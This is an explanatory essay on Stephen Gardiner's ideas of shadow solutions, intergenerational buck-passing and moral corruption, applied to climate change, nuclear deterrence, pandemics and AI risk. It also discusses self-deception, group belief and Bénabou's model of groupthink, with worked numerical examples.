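# Shadow solutions and rationalized inaction in the face of existential risk

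## Why long-term dangers tempt each generation to pass on the cost

A shadow solution is a policy, pledge or treaty that looks like a response to a grave long-term danger but meets only the narrower concerns of decision-makers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed the idea to explain why climate agreements kept falling short of their own aims. Shadow solutions are a form of rationalized inaction, in which people do too little or nothing and defend this with reasons that would not survive fair scrutiny. The stakes are highest when the danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

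Some practices bring benefits now and harm much later. Gardiner argues that this timing tempts the people who could stop them to carry on. It also gives them a reason to disguise what they are doing, from others and from themselves, which Gardiner calls moral corruption.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes any catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Under this definition, Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, even though he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. The lower figure excludes wars that kill billions of people if the survivors eventually rebuild.

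One familiar explanation of why extinction would be a moral failure, and not only a very bad event, is the welfare lost from all the good lives that would never happen. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both reject this explanation because they think nonexistence cannot harm merely possible people. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that if humanity unanimously decided to end itself, it would still wrong the dead, because earlier people gave up lives and livelihoods for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that this argument depends on an unsupported assumption about "existential benefits", roughly the idea that coming into existence can benefit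 a person. If she is right, the argument is closer to the one about lost welfare than it seems.

A plainer ground for objection is the conduct of the people who let the catastrophe happen. They may have taken modest benefits and left severe harms to others who had no say. Gardiner (2026), in *We Never Had Paris*, calls this buck-passing and thinks any reasonable ethical theory will forbid it. Utilitarians will object that the harms outweigh the benefits, people who ground ethics in duties will object that it fails to respect the victims, and virtue ethicists will see self-indulgence or callousness. This objection requires actual victims. In an extinction, they are the last people alive, and it matters a good deal to the objection whether those are the deciders' distant descendants or the deciders themselves.

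### From the prisoner's dilemma to the intergenerational problem

Much writing on climate policy treats the obstacle as a conflict between countries, and its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, states the dilemma as two claims about agents deciding whether to pollute:

- **PD1:** each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which no one does.
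- **PD2:** each agent, when it has the power to decide for itself, prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do.

Suppose, for illustration, that polluting gives a country a benefit of 3 but does 2 units of harm to each of two countries, including itself. If neither country pollutes, each gets 0, and if both do, each gets 3 − 4 = −1. Yet whatever the other does, a country is better off by 1 if it pollutes, so both pollute and end up worse off than if neither had.

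A known solution to this problem is for the countries to agree on a penalty, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". A fine of 2 on polluters makes holding back the better choice for each country. Building an authority to collect the fine is hard without a world government, but every country has a reason to want such an authority. Countries also deal with each other on trade and security, which gives them other ways to reward cooperation.

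All this assumes that governments represent their citizens in perpetuity, including citizens not yet born. Gardiner drops the assumption and supposes that each generation looks after itself. In the purest case the generations do not even overlap. The result is the pure intergenerational problem:

- **PIP1:** almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
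- **PIP2:** each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

The "almost" in PIP1 matters a great deal. Suppose each generation gains 1 by leaving the problem to later ones, and its choice makes every later generation lose 2.

| Generation | Own gain | Cost from predecessors | Result if all pass the buck | Result if all show restraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
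| First | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | +1 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Fourth | +1 | −6 | −5 | 0 |

If every generation passes the buck, the *n*th ends up with 3 − 2*n*, so the tenth gets −17. Every generation but the first would prefer that all of them held back. But a later generation cannot change what earlier ones did. The third, for example, inherits a loss of 4 whatever it does, so it ends with −3 if it passes the buck and −4 if it holds back.

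Penalties cannot solve this problem. A fine of more than 1 would deter the first generation, but the people with a reason to impose it arrive after that generation has gone. Reciprocity fails for the same reason. If the second generation holds back, the third benefits and the first gets nothing in return. Unlike a country in the prisoner's dilemma, which wants a collective deal but is tempted to cheat on it, the first generation is better off with no deal at all (+1 against 0). Once it defects, its successors lose their reason to comply, an effect Gardiner compares to a row of dominoes.

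Gardiner calls the resulting pattern the tyranny of the contemporary. The table probably understates it for climate change, where delay makes the problem worse as well as passing it on. New investment in fossil fuels makes a later transition more expensive, and a generation in desperate circumstances might have to harm its successors in self-defence.

The model assumes that each generation cares only about its own period, but real generations overlap and often love their grandchildren. Without that assumption the temptation weakens, so the model is better read as a description of a persistent pressure than as a forecast. Gardiner concedes that overlap complicates the problem but doubts that it solves it. One reason may be that today's children can press claims only for their own lifetimes, while by one estimate Gardiner cites, 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere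 after a thousand years. The burden is also uneven among people alive at the same time. In a study of extreme weather that Gardiner also cites, warming made little difference to the lifetime exposure of people over 55 in 2020, while children under 10 faced about a fourfold increase even if warming stopped at 1.5°C.

The intergenerational problem is one of four "storms" in what Gardiner calls a perfect moral storm. The global storm is the conflict between countries, made worse because the poor are often the most exposed and the least able to hold the rich to account. The ecological storm is the harm that humans pass on to other species. The theoretical storm is that existing theories and institutions deal poorly with scientific uncertainty, duties to the far future and people whose existence depends on present choices. The storms strengthen one another, and shadow solutions become attractive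 because they let a generation appear to act. Gardiner thinks any explanation of climate failure must include this analysis, but does not claim that it is sufficient.

### Dangers that could kill the people deciding

Gardiner's *Paris in a Stormy Climate* lists nuclear proliferation and artificial intelligence among the other plausible cases, most of them impure or "degenerate" versions of the model. These cases do not obviously fit, because someone burning coal can expect to die before the worst of the warming, while a minister in charge of a nuclear arsenal, or the head of an AI company or a health department, may still be alive when a catastrophe happens. If it could kill them and their families, self-interest should be enough to make them prevent it, without any theory of duties to the future.

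Shulman and Thornley estimate how much people alive today would benefit from preventing catastrophes. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 5% for nuclear war) into a risk of at least 17% that one of these kills 5 billion people or more. Spread evenly over the decades, that gives an American about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They estimate that a package of precautions, from prototype vaccines to AI safety research, would cost under $400 billion for the decade. If the package cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the American lives saved would be worth at least $646 billion by the government's methods, with about $517 billion of that benefit going to people already alive.

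The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and more than half of the 17% comes from the AI estimate, the most speculative of the three. Still, a cut of about 0.08 points would be enough for the benefits to living Americans alone to cover the package's cost. The living would therefore gain from spending that governments have not done, which is hard to reconcile with the view that self-interest suffices. It is also hard to reconcile with the pure intergenerational problem, which explains neglect by supposing that the living gain from it.

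The usual explanation for inaction is that leaders have short horizons. The engineer Martin Hellman put the annual risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia growing out of something like the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 0.02% and 0.5%. At the top of that range, the chance of at least one such war is about 2% over a four-year term (1 − 0.995⁴) and about 39% over a century (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At the bottom, even the century's risk is only about 2%. A leader who ignores the danger will therefore probably leave office before a war happens, while the expense and political trouble of prevention fall within the term. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) adds that policies which lower the risk earn little credit, because it is so hard to prove what they prevented.

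But leaders still face the danger after they leave office. At 0.5% a year, a leader with thirty more years to live faces a total risk of about 14%. So the reply works only if leaders care more about their careers than their survival, or if they do not feel the danger. Rendall gives some grounds for the second possibility, observing that people tend to underestimate rare disasters they haven't experienced recently and can mistake a long run without accidents for proof of safety.

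Rendall also thinks nuclear deterrence can be a case of buck-passing proper. Its benefits, such as status and a supposedly lower risk of conventional war, come immediately. Its harms could come tomorrow, but if the annual risk is low, they will more likely come after the present generation has died, and most will fall on later people. Rendall wrote earlier, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, that deterrence gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed".

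A generation that could itself die from a danger may still pass it on, but only if the risk is low enough, or the benefits seem large enough, for the gamble to look good. As a rough illustration, suppose deterrence is worth 1 unit to a generation that runs a 14% risk of war, and war would do 5 units of harm to that generation and to each one after it. The generation's own expected harm is 0.7, less than the benefit, so it keeps the weapons and imposes an expected harm of 0.7 on every successor. If war would do 10 units of harm instead, the generation's own expected harm rises to 1.4, and self-interest favours giving the weapons up.

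Public opinion fits this calculation poorly. In two 2018 surveys, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at nearly 50%. Yet in mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. People who give such odds are not counting on dying before a nuclear war comes. Rendall suggests that many see no feasible way to disarm and turn to problems that look easier, which is closer to despair or procrastination than to exploitation.

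Stärk (2025) observes in *False Twins* that climate risks accumulate and intensify from one generation to the next, whereas a nuclear risk is over once a generation has survived it. The fourth generation in the table inherits three generations' worth of damage, while the fourth generation of a nuclear peace inherits the arsenals and faces the same risk anew. The chance that some generation suffers a nuclear war keeps growing, but the danger looks manageable at any given moment, and Stärk expects the appeal of deterrence to outlast that of fossil fuels.

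Pandemics fit the intergenerational model least well. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 has come about once a century, so someone with forty years to live has roughly a one-in-three chance of experiencing the next. Each government passes the problem mainly to its successor. Gardiner's model allows for this, since its groups can be any size and its periods any length. But voters outlive governments and can punish them, so the remedies that fail between generations are at least available between governments.

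With AI, taking the risk may be in the interest of people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if launching it has a probability *x* of immediately killing everyone. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left to live without it and about 1,400 with it, thanks to the medicine it would bring. Launching it then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the figure were 60, the threshold would fall to about 33%. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than a decade.

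The model leaves out future generations by design. On its assumptions, people alive today could rationally accept a gamble that might destroy humanity's future. The potential benefit to them is large, so this is not buck-passing in Gardiner's sense, but the conflict of interest between present and future people is at least as sharp. People alive today also disagree about what is in their interest. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. They may not get to make the choice collectively, either. Companies and countries racing each other face something like the original prisoner's dilemma, and Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things equal, the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go first.

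## Moral corruption: how people hide a wrong from themselves

People rarely say that they are leaving a burden to their successors. They say that the science is unsettled, or that they have already done a good deal, and often they believe it. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2013) describes moral corruption as a distortion of how people talk and think, which stops them "even seeing the problem in the right way".

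Moral corruption can happen without a bribe. An official who takes cash to approve a coal plant knows what the cash is for, but one who approves it after deciding, without much thought, that later generations will be rich enough to cope may feel no guilt.

Honest error is hard to tell apart from moral corruption because the two can look the same from outside. But we should expect honest mistakes to fall on both sides of a question, and the people who make them to accept correction. Corrupted reasoning leans towards the conclusion that suits the reasoner, and when one excuse fails, another tends to replace it.

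Weakness of will leaves a person's judgement intact. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't may feel guilty about it. Moral corruption distorts the judgement itself, so the person sees nothing to feel guilty about. Gardiner also allows that people can judge correctly what is right and simply not want to do it.

### Eight strategies

Gardiner's 2006 article lists eight ways in which people can bring this about, though it explains only selective attention at any length. The others are easy enough to illustrate:

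- **Distraction:** a government facing questions about its coal plants might start a national argument about plastic straws.
- **Complacency:** people stress that they are "doing something" and do not ask whether it is enough, an example Gardiner gives in CRITIQUE's *Interview with Professor Stephen M. Gardiner on climate change and philosophy* (2021).
- **Unreasonable doubt:** someone goes on questioning basic climate science however much evidence arrives.
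- **Selective attention:** a politician talks at length about what a climate policy would cost and never mentions the cost of having none.
- **Delusion:** negotiators who have signed a weak treaty come to believe their own speeches about it.
- **Pandering:** leaders offer a plan that suits their present supporters and present it as a victory for future generations.
- **False witness:** a minister who knows that a treaty is weak tells the public that it is historic.
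- **Hypocrisy:** a country urges its neighbours to close their coal mines while it opens new ones.

The list includes both self-deception and plain lying, since the minister who bears false witness knows the testimony is false. Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, observes that Gardiner's book characterizes moral corruption in several ways but concentrates on corruption of the understanding. Lies still matter to that narrower topic because they give other people something comfortable to believe.

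### Selective attention

Selective attention is hard to catch because it requires no false statements. Climate change raises so many difficulties that a speaker can nearly always find a real one to cite as a reason for delay. Gardiner's examples are politicians who dwell on scientific uncertainty, how hard it is to change the way people live, or simple economic calculations with high discount rates. They say much less about the scientific consensus or the burdens they are leaving to future generations.

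A discount rate is the percentage by which economists mark down a future cost for each year until it occurs. At 5% a year, $1 billion of damage a century from now counts as about $7.6 million today. At 1%, it counts as about $370 million. Economists can disagree in good faith about which rate is right. Someone who quotes only the 5% figure and treats the matter as settled has said nothing untrue, but has made the damage look about fifty times smaller than it would at 1%.

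Gardiner raises "a very unpleasant thought", that theorists may be doing the same thing. Their usual model, a conflict between countries, may be popular partly because it suits people alive today. It draws attention to international politics and scientific uncertainty, which make action look difficult, and away from duties to later generations, which make action look obligatory. It also assumes that governments represent future citizens, which removes the intergenerational problem from the analysis. Failure to cooperate then looks like something countries do to themselves, when much of the harm will fall on people who had no part in the decision.

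Gardiner criticizes a survey of climate game theory by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad that claims to be exhaustive. It assumes that no country gains, economically or geopolitically, if all of them pollute instead of all cutting back. Gardiner points out that this excludes buck-passing, since a buck-passing generation does gain when everyone pollutes. The survey then suggests that the main obstacle to a climate agreement may be that leading governments have not grasped how serious the risk is. If Gardiner is right, those governments could fully understand the risk and still prefer to leave it to their successors.

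The assumption that governments protect their citizens indefinitely may also conflict with the rest of the standard model. Gardiner argues that if it were true, governments would have much less reason to cheat on a climate agreement, and the prisoner's dilemma might vanish. Whether it would depends on whether a country's emissions harm that country more than they benefit it. In the earlier two-country example, if counting later generations raised a polluter's harm to itself from 2 to 4 and left its benefit at 3, it would do better not to pollute, whatever its neighbour did. But a small country suffers only a small fraction of the damage from its own emissions, even counting later generations, so it would still gain by leaving the cuts to others.

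None of this shows that theorists chose the prisoner's dilemma because it was convenient. They may have used it because it was already a standard tool for studying arms races and shared fisheries, and Gardiner offers his suspicion only as a possibility. His narrower point is more secure. A generation faces two problems: sharing costs among the countries of its own time and protecting everyone who comes later. The first probably calls for much smaller cuts in emissions, so success at it is poor evidence that anyone is trying to solve the second.

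### The Dashwoods and the shrinking promise

Gardiner uses the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811) to show how a clear duty can wear away. Henry Dashwood, on his deathbed, has asked his son John to look after John's stepmother and three half-sisters, and John has promised to do everything in his power to make them comfortable. Neither man named a sum, but John has privately settled on £3,000, which he can easily spare because he is about to gain another £4,000 a year. He then talks it over with his wife, Fanny.

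| John's plan | Argument that leads to it |
|---|---|
| £3,000, or £1,000 for each half-sister | His own first reading of the promise |
| £1,500, or £500 each | The larger gift would rob their little boy, half-sisters are hardly relations, and the father named no sum |
| £100 a year to the stepmother | The sisters will eventually share £10,000 and need no capital from John |
| £50 now and then | The stepmother might live another fifteen years, and a family with a secure income would only spend more |
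| Help with moving house, and presents of fish and game | The father cannot have meant money at all |

John suggests most of these cuts himself. Fanny raises the objections, and he finds a sum that meets them. By the fourth row he is proposing occasional gifts of less than five days' worth of his new income, and by the end he announces that he will "strictly fulfil" his engagement.

Several of the arguments have some merit. A father does owe something to his son, and an annuity is an open-ended commitment. Neither John nor Fanny denies that a promise to a dying man counts, and Gardiner notes that Fanny's appeal to their son assumes people have duties to the next generation. But each argument starts from the amount the previous one reached. John never goes back to ask what would make the women comfortable, and nobody in the conversation speaks for them.

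This is why Gardiner thinks rival moral claims are useful to someone who wants to escape a duty. If John had said he preferred to keep the money, he would have had to see himself as a man who breaks his word. By saying he must not rob his child, he can keep the money and feel he has behaved well.

### Kant on arguing with duty

The idea behind the example comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant observes that people feel their needs and wishes as a counterweight to duty, and that this gives them a propensity to argue against its strict demands. Gardiner builds a definition out of these remarks, which Di Paola quotes. Moral corruption is a tendency to rationalize that:

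- casts doubt on whether a moral claim is valid, or on how strict it is;
- does so by trying to pervert the claim's status and substance;
- aims to make the claim fit our wishes and inclinations better;
- destroys the features for which we respected it.

The Dashwoods do all of this in a few pages. Fanny questions whether the promise is valid by supposing that John's father was light-headed when he asked for it, and John questions how strict it is by recalling that it mentioned no sum. Together they rewrite its content until it matches what they wanted to do anyway. The promise was worth respecting because it could require John to give up something he wanted to keep, and their version no longer can.

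Kant thought that moral philosophy could help, because ordinary people know their duty well enough but are easily led astray. But Gardiner doubts that people facing these temptations could rely on themselves to grasp the best moral theories and apply them correctly, even if those theories were available. On this view, people would treat a better argument for protecting the future the same way they treated the promise.

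### From private excuses to public debate

Austen's scene involves two people in a room, and Gardiner's real interest is in what happens when a whole society reasons this way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people alive now gain by passing severe costs to others who cannot hold them to account.
2. Most of them want to think of themselves as decent, and want others to think so too.
3. They therefore welcome arguments that seem to permit what they are doing, and check those arguments less carefully than they should.
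4. Politicians, experts and journalists repeat the arguments that people welcome, until the terms of the debate favour them.
5. People who reason in those terms, including some who have no wish to pass on any costs, fail to see that anyone is doing so.

Moral corruption depends on the wish to seem decent. A completely callous generation wouldn't bother with excuses, so moral corruption is a sign that moral demands still influence people to some degree.

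The claim about careless checking is psychological, so the fictional Dashwoods can illustrate it but not support it. The philosopher Henry Shue describes a possible real example in *Climate dreaming* (2017), the hope that later generations will use machines and plantations to remove carbon dioxide from the air. If they can, small emissions cuts are enough for now, and the expensive work can wait. Shue thinks the hope is groundless because some damage will be irreversible by then and because the crops needed to capture carbon may compete with food for the poor. He thinks people hold on to it because it spares them a choice between paying for larger cuts and thinking badly of themselves.

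Shue calls moral corruption "intellectual sloth, serving self-interest", and says that resisting it takes only a sense of justice, some study and some hard thinking. Shue is more optimistic than Gardiner, and "sloth" doesn't quite fit John and Fanny, who work hard at their reasons and are lazy only about checking them.

The step from private excuses to a distorted public debate is the weakest. In most political disputes, opponents have good reason to challenge each other's convenient arguments. If employers argue for lower wages, for example, a trade union will soon respond. But future people can't take part in the debate, and if everyone who does gains from the same blind spot, competition between them will not expose it. So the step looks more plausible for harms that fall on distant generations than for dangers such as pandemics, where many of the likely victims are alive and can object.

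### Objections to the idea

Di Paola objects that the focus on reasoning misses the real obstacle. Gardiner himself traces the climate problem to the motives of people, firms and governments, who mostly care about what is near them in time and space. If so, clearing up the debate is at best a modest achievement. Di Paola also raises a dilemma. If people's duties to the future are clear, moral corruption works by shifting their judgement of those duties, so they cannot rely on that judgement to save them. If the duties are unclear, there is no sound judgement to corrupt, and Gardiner implies that they are unclear when he says that existing theories deal poorly with the far future.

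Di Paola also thinks the Dashwoods are a misleading example, because John made a promise and most people have never promised future generations anything. His remedy is for individuals to commit to different ways of living, such as growing food locally, and to keep to them regardless of what others do or what arguments they hear.

Gardiner replies that people can recognize a clear wrong, such as buck-passing, without a complete theory of what is right. Nearly every country ratified the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits its parties to protect the climate for present and future generations. Gardiner regards that as an explicit promise, but thinks it adds only a little to duties people would have had anyway. He also finds Di Paola's resolves too rigid, since a good person should stay open to reasons and new information.

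The reply about clear cases seems right, and it resolves half the dilemma. The appeal to the convention is less convincing against Di Paola, who was writing about individuals, not the governments that signed it. The other half of the dilemma remains, because if temptation distorts judgement, something other than that judgement has to correct it. The Dashwoods suggest one answer, which is to include someone else in the discussion. John might have kept to his £3,000 if his stepmother had been there to ask for it. That would not give anyone better motives, though. Gardiner admits that people can see the right thing and not want to do it, so moral corruption explains only part of the failure to act.

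Talk of corruption can also insult people who mean well. Christopher Preston raised this worry in *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering* (2013) about scientists who study geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. Preston agreed that moral corruption was a danger but did not think it had yet appeared in the early policy discussions. The leading researchers said they did not want geoengineering to replace emissions cuts, and Preston thought others should believe them. Suspicion also does political harm, because well-meaning researchers become defensive when critics hint that they are looking for a way to avoid those cuts.

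Gardiner answers that his subject is public discourse, not the guilt of individuals. He says the question about moral corruption is "how to fight it, not who to blame for it". If anyone's conduct is at issue, he is mainly concerned with the governments and publics who accept an argument, and much less with the people who offer it, just as he is more concerned about John than about Fanny.

They should worry about a kind of argument he calls "creative myopia", in which a person gives strong moral reasons for a course of action after ruling out, for lesser motives, alternatives that the same reasons support better. For instance, someone might dismiss emissions cuts and then say that the world must learn to dim the sun to save poor countries from disaster, even though the cuts would protect those countries more reliably. A researcher could make this argument in good faith, and a government could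 seize on it because dimming the sun is cheap.

Gardiner says he has seen no sign of ethicists losing the chance to work with scientists. In his experience, many scientists already fear that others will misuse their research, and naming the danger helps them express that fear. This is one person's impression, as is Preston's. Gardiner also doesn't keep entirely to public discourse. He repeats a leading researcher's advice not to assume that scientists believe the arguments they publish, which is a remark about their sincerity. It would be hard to accuse a debate of hypocrisy or false witness without implying that somebody in it is a hypocrite or a liar.

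*Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (Hourdequin, 2026) offers a kinder explanation for some of the same behaviour. Hourdequin accepts that some people deliberately obscure what they are doing. Others may hold real values that conflict and be unable to tell which should come first. She calls this moral ambivalence, a term she takes from the philosopher David Wong. Parents may worry about the climate but still want to fly their children to a distant sports competition. A university may want to sell its fossil fuel investments but fear the financial and political consequences.

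Hourdequin finds three habits among people who have some power to act and want to use it. They describe the crisis to young people and then tell them the younger generation can solve it. They train students to fit into the institutions that cause the problem. They also say there is no alternative, and so excuse themselves from looking for one.

She notes that the conflict ends in favour of the status quo in each case. If people were evenly torn between two values, one might expect them to favour the future sometimes. They seldom do, which is some evidence that self-interest is biasing their choices. It is not strong evidence, because people who cannot decide usually carry on as before, and that alone would favour the status quo. Both explanations can also apply at once, since a real conflict of values gives a self-interested person good excuses, as John's duty to his son did.

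Accusations may shame someone who is hiding a wrong, but a person who is honestly torn probably needs a better option, or help in ranking the values at stake. Hourdequin also fears that Gardiner's diagnosis could be self-fulfilling. Some of her students accept it and conclude that ethics is useless in climate policy and that only appeals to self-interest can work.

Gardiner agrees that people hand the problem to the young and claim to have no alternative. But he doubts that concerned people should make their own ambivalence a priority when so much of the problem lies in economic and political structures. He suggests that too much introspection might itself be moral corruption if it distracts from those structures. The students' reaction perplexes him because he thinks narrow self-interest is a large part of what went wrong.

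With the remark about introspection, Gardiner has now suspected moral corruption in theorists who study conflicts between countries, in people who examine their consciences too closely, and in writers who treat every new problem as a case of some older complaint. This is a difficulty for the whole idea, because any emphasis leaves something out, so almost anyone can bring the charge against almost anyone else. The charge needs better evidence than the fact that a view is convenient. A double standard would be such evidence, because someone whose doubts were honest would raise them wherever they applied. Gardiner describes one in the interview with CRITIQUE. He thinks people are quick to raise sceptical questions about the moral claims of animals and future generations, but slow to raise them about living humans, whose value philosophers also dispute.

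## Can an institution deceive itself?

People often say that a bank refused to see its losses, or that a government is in denial about the climate. John Dashwood could mislead himself because one mind held both the promise and the wish to escape it. A bank is made up of many people, so the remark about it may be shorthand for what its managers believed, or it may be true of the bank as a whole. To decide, we need an account of self-deception and an account of group belief.

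### Two accounts of self-deception

On the older account, a self-deceiver lies to herself, deliberately getting herself to believe what she knows to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result. The self-deceiver seems to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and her plan ought to fail because a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

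Some defenders of this account reply by dividing the person into an earlier and a later self. For example, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely concludes that she is innocent. Other defenders divide the mind into parts, one of which hides what it knows from another. Critics find this view of the mind extravagant.

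Both divisions are common in institutions. Staff leave and their successors rely on the files, and people in one department may never hear what those in another know. A senior official could order a reassuring report today, confident that in five years nobody will remember how she got it. So the intentional account may fit some organizations better than it fits most individuals.

The philosopher Alfred Mele drops the intention. On his account a self-deceiver is someone whose wishes bias the way she handles evidence. Suppose a minister wants to believe that her country will meet its climate target. She deceives herself if all of these conditions hold:

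1. Her belief that the country will meet the target is false.
2. What she wants biases the way she treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment leads her to the belief, and not by some freak route.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief more strongly.
5. She consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the country will miss the target.
6. She reaches the belief through what she takes to be careful, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that she directed it properly.

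Mele offers these conditions as sufficient, so there may be other ways to deceive oneself. None of the conditions requires the minister to know the truth or to plan to avoid it. She might search a pessimistic forecast for mistakes and accept an optimistic one with little scrutiny. John Dashwood fits this description well, since he never sets out to mislead himself about his promise.

Critics think Mele's account leaves out people who seem to know the truth at some level. For example, a student says her biology class is going well, but she won't look at her test results and hurries away when the teacher wants to talk to her. Mele's defenders seem right to reply that a suspicion that she is doing badly would explain this behaviour just as well as hidden knowledge.

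It is harder to explain why a wish biases belief only sometimes. Mele's answer is that people weigh how bad each possible mistake would be for them. A man who loves a brand of chocolate will demand a lot of evidence before he accepts that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade organization, he could lose his credibility by being wrong, so he would investigate more carefully. By this reasoning, our minister is at particular risk of deceiving herself if she will have left office before anyone can check the target.

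### What it means for a group to believe something

On one view, a group believing something just means that most of its members believe it. Collective self-deception is then a motivated false belief that many people share, each against the evidence available to them. The philosopher Roy Dings adds that it is social only if they use one another to maintain it. Someone who believes climate change is harmless because she wants to is deceiving herself on her own, even if all her neighbours agree with her. If a science class shakes her confidence and she seeks out like-minded friends to restore it, her self-deception has become social.

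Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. A company's directors may commit to accepting whatever the chief executive recommends, while several of them privately think the recommendation is foolish. As directors, those who disagree must still act in that role as though they accept it.

The two views differ on what it would take for NASA to have deceived itself about the rubber O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. Some people at NASA did not believe the rings were safe. The biologist Robert Trivers argues that the agency had strong incentives to see the risk as small, and that its safety unit mishandled data showing danger at certain temperatures. If an institution's beliefs are those of its individual members, whether NASA deceived itself depends on how many people shared the official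 belief. On Gilbert's view, it could have done so however many dissented, because the agency as a body had accepted that the rings were safe and possessed the evidence that they were not.

Gilbert's view captures something that counting individual members' beliefs misses, but it makes self-deception hard to tell from lying. If every director privately knows that a pledge will fail and the board announces it anyway, the board is deceiving the public. A reasonable test is whether the group relies on the belief in its own decisions. NASA relied on its belief that the shuttle was safe when it launched. A company that calls its product safe while quietly setting aside money for lawsuits doesn't believe its own announcement.

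Many real cases will mix self-deception with deception of others. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, suggests that the two interact to distort what groups believe. A press office might invent a comforting line that colleagues come to believe after repeating it for years. But if an institution has buried the evidence so thoroughly that a new employee cannot find it, that employee is misinformed rather than self-deceived.

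### How denial spreads through a group

Neither view of group belief explains why sensible people in the same office should all go wrong together. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offers a model in which each member has a reason to deny bad news because the others are denying it. It runs as follows:

1. The members share a project, and each one's result depends on what all of them do.
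2. They all receive the same news about it, good or bad.
3. Each either accepts bad news or finds a way to ignore, reinterpret or forget it.
4. Each decides whether to put more into the project.
5. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread about what they expect.

Suppose four partners have a project with a 90% chance of being sound. Investing costs a partner 0.5. Each partner who invests adds 1 to every partner's final payoff, including her own, if the project is sound, and subtracts 1 if it is unsound. While a partner waits for the result, her feelings about the payoff she expects are worth 0.3 times that payoff, so expecting to gain 4 is worth 1.2 to her.

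Now suppose bad news shows that the project is unsound. If the other three accept the news, they don't invest, and the fourth gets 0 if she does the same. If she denies it, she loses 0.5 by investing and another 1 later, but in the meantime she enjoys expecting a gain of 4, which is worth 1.2 to her. Her total is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, so she does better to accept the news.

If the other three are in denial, they invest, and she loses 3 whatever she does. If she faces the facts, she also dreads the loss, for a total of −3 − 0.9 = −3.9. If she joins them, she gives up 0.5 and later loses 4, but until then she can hope. Her hope is only partial, because she knows she forgets bad news and so falls back on the original odds. She expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, which is worth 0.96 to her in the meantime. Her total is −4.5 + 0.96 = −3.54, so denial is now the better choice.

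| The other three | She faces the facts | She denies the news |
|---|---:|---:|
| Face the facts | 0 | −0.3 |
| Deny the news | −3.9 | −3.54 |

Denial costs her 1.5 in both rows, but the comfort it brings rises from 1.2 to 1.86 because she now has a dread to escape. The same four people could therefore settle into either realism or denial after the same news, and denial leaves each 4.5 poorer. Economists usually explain herds by saying that people copy others or guess that others know something they don't, but none of these four is doing either.

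In general, Bénabou shows that a group can settle into either realism or denial, for some strength of feeling, when (1 − *q*)(*G* + *L*) < (1 − *α*)*L*. Here *q* is the chance that the project is sound, *G* and *L* are what each member gains or loses if everyone invests, and 1 − *α* is the share of a member's result that depends on the others. The condition holds in the example, since 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 is less than 0.75 × 4 = 3. Both outcomes are then possible if the strength of feeling is between about 0.24 and 0.38. With weaker feelings full denial would not last, and with stronger ones even a group of realists would start to slip into denial.

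One member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others only when that denial harms them. If a football team overrates its chances and so trains harder, each player benefits from the others' mistake. This makes the truth about the team's chances less bad and easier to face.

The same reasoning explains why denial tends to spread down a hierarchy. Staff can lose their jobs because of a manager's delusions, while a clerk's delusions do the manager little harm. The staff therefore have more reason to adopt the manager's attitude than the manager has to adopt theirs.

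It also explains why groups mistreat people who bring bad news. Once all four partners have invested, someone who reminds them of the facts cannot save their money and only replaces a hope worth 0.96 with a dread worth −1.2. Yet before any news arrived, each partner would have paid up to 0.57 for a guarantee that the group would face it. Bénabou concludes that organizations should protect whistle-blowers and appoint devil's advocates early, because later nobody will want to listen.

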